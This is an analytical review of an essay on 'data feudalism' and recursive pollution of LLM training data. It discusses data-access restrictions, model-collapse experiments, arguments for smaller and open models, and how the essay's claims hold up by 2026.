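1. Companies that could afford to build LLMs collected as much of the public internet as they could reach.
2. They shared large datasets fairly freely until ChatGPT became popular and everyone saw what the data were worth.
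3. Owners began to restrict access or ask for money. *The New York Times*, for example, demanded compensation for articles that had already gone into other companies' models.
4. The early collectors kept their copies, which gives them a lasting advantage over newcomers.
5. The people who wrote the posts and the code have little say in any of this. They agreed to the platforms' terms, but the authors regard that consent as coerced.

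Building an LLM from scratch cost about $100 million by the authors' estimate, so most organizations use someone else's foundation model. The authors gave examples of restricted access to data but didn't measure how much had become unavailable.

### Data as land

In a feudal system, the monarch owned the land and granted large parts of it to vassals in return for loyalty, taxes and soldiers. Serfs worked the land, owed their lord part of what they produced and couldn't leave. The essay compares data to the land, the big platforms to the lords and users to the serfs, with no equivalent of the monarch. It also compares early data collectors to squatters, who hope to become the legal owners of land by occupying it openly for long enough.

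Figueroa and his two co-authors asked ChatGPT to define data feudalism and replied "Well, not quite", because they wanted data to be the land in the feudal analogy. Later, the essay describes the concentration of power in almost the same words as ChatGPT's definition. A later Tech Policy Press article, *Protecting Society from Radioactive Data*, credits all three with the term, although ChatGPT's answer suggests that something close to it was already in use.

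The comparison has a serious weakness that the essay doesn't discuss, which is that people can copy data. Villagers lose a field when a lord takes it, but a public web page is still there for other companies after one company copies it. Restricting access therefore works best for data that outsiders never had, such as search logs or new posts behind a login.

Copies of older public text already exist. Common Crawl, a free collection of web pages, held about 130 trillion tokens (pieces of text averaging about 0.8 of an English word), according to *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022). They put the largest training sets at around 10 trillion tokens in 2024. Even if only a tenth of Common Crawl were usable, a newcomer could have assembled a training set of about that size. Computing costs and copyright lawsuits were probably bigger obstacles for newcomers than a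 lack of old public text.

Users also have more freedom than serfs, since they can close their accounts. But their old posts and contacts stay behind, so this part of the comparison has some basis.

### How recursive pollution works

The authors' second concern is the quality of the data that remain open. Recursive pollution works like this:

1. An LLM produces a false statement in confident prose.
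2. Someone publishes it online.
3. A developer collects the page along with millions of others and can't easily tell that a machine wrote it.
4. The next model learns the false statement from its training data.
5. That model repeats it, perhaps with new errors, and the cycle starts again.

Most of the research is about a related problem, model collapse, in which later models also lose rare material. This can happen even if no model makes a mistake. Suppose that one in 1,000 sentences about animals mentions the okapi, and that a model learns this proportion perfectly. If it then writes 1,000 new sentences, the chance that none of them mentions the okapi is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. In that case, a successor trained only on those sentences would learn nothing about the okapi, and no later model in the chain could recover the lost information.

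In simple settings like this one, the time it takes to lose a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text, according to *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024). Common words can last a very long time, so rare ones are most at risk.

### Experiments with models trained on model output

The best-known experiment on model collapse appears in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). Figueroa and his co-authors praised an early version of it in their essay. Shumailov's team fine-tuned a small language model with 125 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on Wikipedia text. They had it predict what followed each short block of the text, then fine-tuned the next model on those predictions, and repeated this for several generations.

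In one version of the experiment, the researchers discarded the original text after the first round. The models got worse at predicting real text, and by the ninth generation a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. In the other version, they kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, and performance fell only slightly.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that discarding old data is unrealistic because new web pages don't replace the old ones. They trained small language models from scratch on a collection of children's stories and had each model write a new collection of the same size. The next model learned either from the new stories alone ("replace") or from the original stories and all those generated so far ("accumulate"). The table gives the loss, which is lower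 when a model better predicts stories it hasn't seen.

| Model | First model | Fourth, accumulate | Fourth, replace | Tenth, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Same model, writing with a strong preference for likely words | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not reported |

Accumulating data also gives later models more to train on, which could have explained the benefit. To check this, the researchers trained the small GPT-2 on equally large datasets generated entirely by the previous model. Its loss at the fourth round was 2.18, worse than the first model's 1.82, so the amount of data didn't fully explain the benefit.

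The second row may also help explain the decline that Shumailov and colleagues saw, since their method of generating text favored likely continuations too.

These experiments were small, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data was machine-generated. The result was also weaker for pictures of faces, where accumulating data slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Details like glasses mostly disappeared from the generated faces.

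Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of their result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. Call the first model's error E. If each generation replaces the data, the error after n generations is

E × n

If equal batches of data accumulate, it is

E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²)

After ten generations the error is 10E in the first case and about 1.55E in the second, where it never exceeds about 1.64E. In the second case, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the training data, so its noise moves the model only 1/n as much. Because the error is measured as a square, that batch adds only E/n² to it.

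Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, were more pessimistic. They found that even 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. In their simplest case, with plenty of data, the synthetic part adds an error of about

p² × D

where p is its share of the training data and D measures how much it differs from real data. Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't remove this error. But when p is 1%, the added error is only a ten-thousandth of D, compared with a quarter of D when p is 50%. "Collapse" here means that the model stops improving, possibly at a very good level, and not that it falls apart.

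Much of the disagreement comes from definitions like this. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, went through 28 papers and found eight different meanings of model collapse. They concluded that a catastrophic decline in average performance is unlikely under realistic conditions, but that models will lose some rare material, and nobody knows how much or how fast. (Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation experiments, so this isn't an independent verdict on them.)

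More recent work mostly supports keeping human text in training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the standard remedy for model collapse. It is still unclear how much human text is enough, and *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small, fixed shares of real data don't stop the collapse.

The essay's rule that machine learning systems "should not eat their own output" therefore seems too strict. Developers can probably use some model output safely if they keep enough human text. However, these experiments mainly measured how well models predict ordinary text, so they don't address the worry Figueroa and his co-authors had about false statements. A model could predict ordinary text very well and still repeat an invented court case that appeared on 50 websites in its training data.

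### Smaller models and open data

The authors mainly recommend using fewer enormous general models. They argue that a model built to handle almost anything is also easier to manipulate, so a designer should ask how much generality the job needs. They cite medical pathology, where experts had improved models by carefully choosing the data, and social scientists who found that small fine-tuned models classified texts more reliably than general ones. General models have improved a lot since 2024, so someone would have to repeat the social science comparison before relying on it now.

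They also want the whole process of building an LLM to be open. The makers of Llama and Mistral had released their models' weights, or learned numbers, which lets other people run and modify the models. The OLMo project released the training data and tools as well. If OLMo outputs a false claim, a researcher can search its training data for the source, which isn't possible with the weights alone.

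Like BIML's 2020 report, the essay recommends that developers keep old versions of datasets, and it adds that they should also keep the tools that processed them. Software companies keep old versions of source code so they can later find the cause of a flaw. Keeping old datasets would also preserve older human text, which seems to be the best protection against model collapse.

None of this completely frees a small organization from the large companies, because a specialized model often starts as someone else's foundation model.

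### Control and causes

McGraw and colleagues also distinguish between using a model to control something, such as the US economy, and using it to understand causes, such as when finding out what a gene does. They recommend including every input that helps when the goal is control, but as few as possible when the goal is to understand causes, because the numbers inside a large model may have no meaning of their own.

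For example, a model might predict a heating bill from two thermometers that always show the same temperature. If the correct rule is to multiply the temperature by −3 and add a constant, the model could give the thermometers weights of −3 and 0, or 97 and −100, and make identical predictions. Anyone who concluded from the second pair of weights that the second thermometer matters most would be wrong. The authors think this problem also undermines attempts to explain what generative AI systems do.

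The warning is sound, but having few inputs isn't enough to establish a cause. Ice cream sales alone can predict drownings, because people buy more ice cream and swim more in hot weather. Removing temperature from the model makes it simpler but more misleading about why people drown. An experiment that changes one thing at a time is usually much better evidence of cause.

### The essay's claims in 2026

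The essay cited a forecast by Villalobos and colleagues that LLM developers would be using the full supply of public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032, with a median year of 2028. The forecasters estimated the usable supply at about 400 trillion tokens, after removing poor text and allowing for some repetition, and estimated that training sets were growing about 2.4 times a year. At that rate, a training set of 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would grow to about 58 trillion in 2026 and 330 trillion in 2028.

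At least one leading company is probably well short of the limit, though it's too early to say that the forecast was wrong. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Villalobos and colleagues associated full use of the supply with about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, 500 times as many. If developers increase model size and data in proportion, computing grows with the square of the data, so 10²⁶ operations would correspond to roughly 18 trillion tokens. Anthropic may have used several times more, since developers often train smaller models on extra data.

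McCandlish also said that many recent gains came from better algorithms and not only from more computing power. This weakens the essay's claim that the software is "beside the point". It also suggests that a company's lead may depend on its research methods as well as its data, although better methods still need data.

The effects of recursive pollution don't show up in overall performance so far. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows charts of text prediction error falling over time for both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Because this error is an average, it could hide the loss of rare material.

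The essay's claim about reasoning has aged worst. According to the essay, LLM output may appear to come from "logic, understanding, and reasoning, but it is not". By July 2026 the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that month, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. Someone could still argue that LLMs don't reason in some philosophical sense, but that is no longer a good reason to expect little of their output.

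The essay's description of training is also incomplete for current models. It concentrates on the first stage, in which models learn the statistics of word sequences. Kaplan describes a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.
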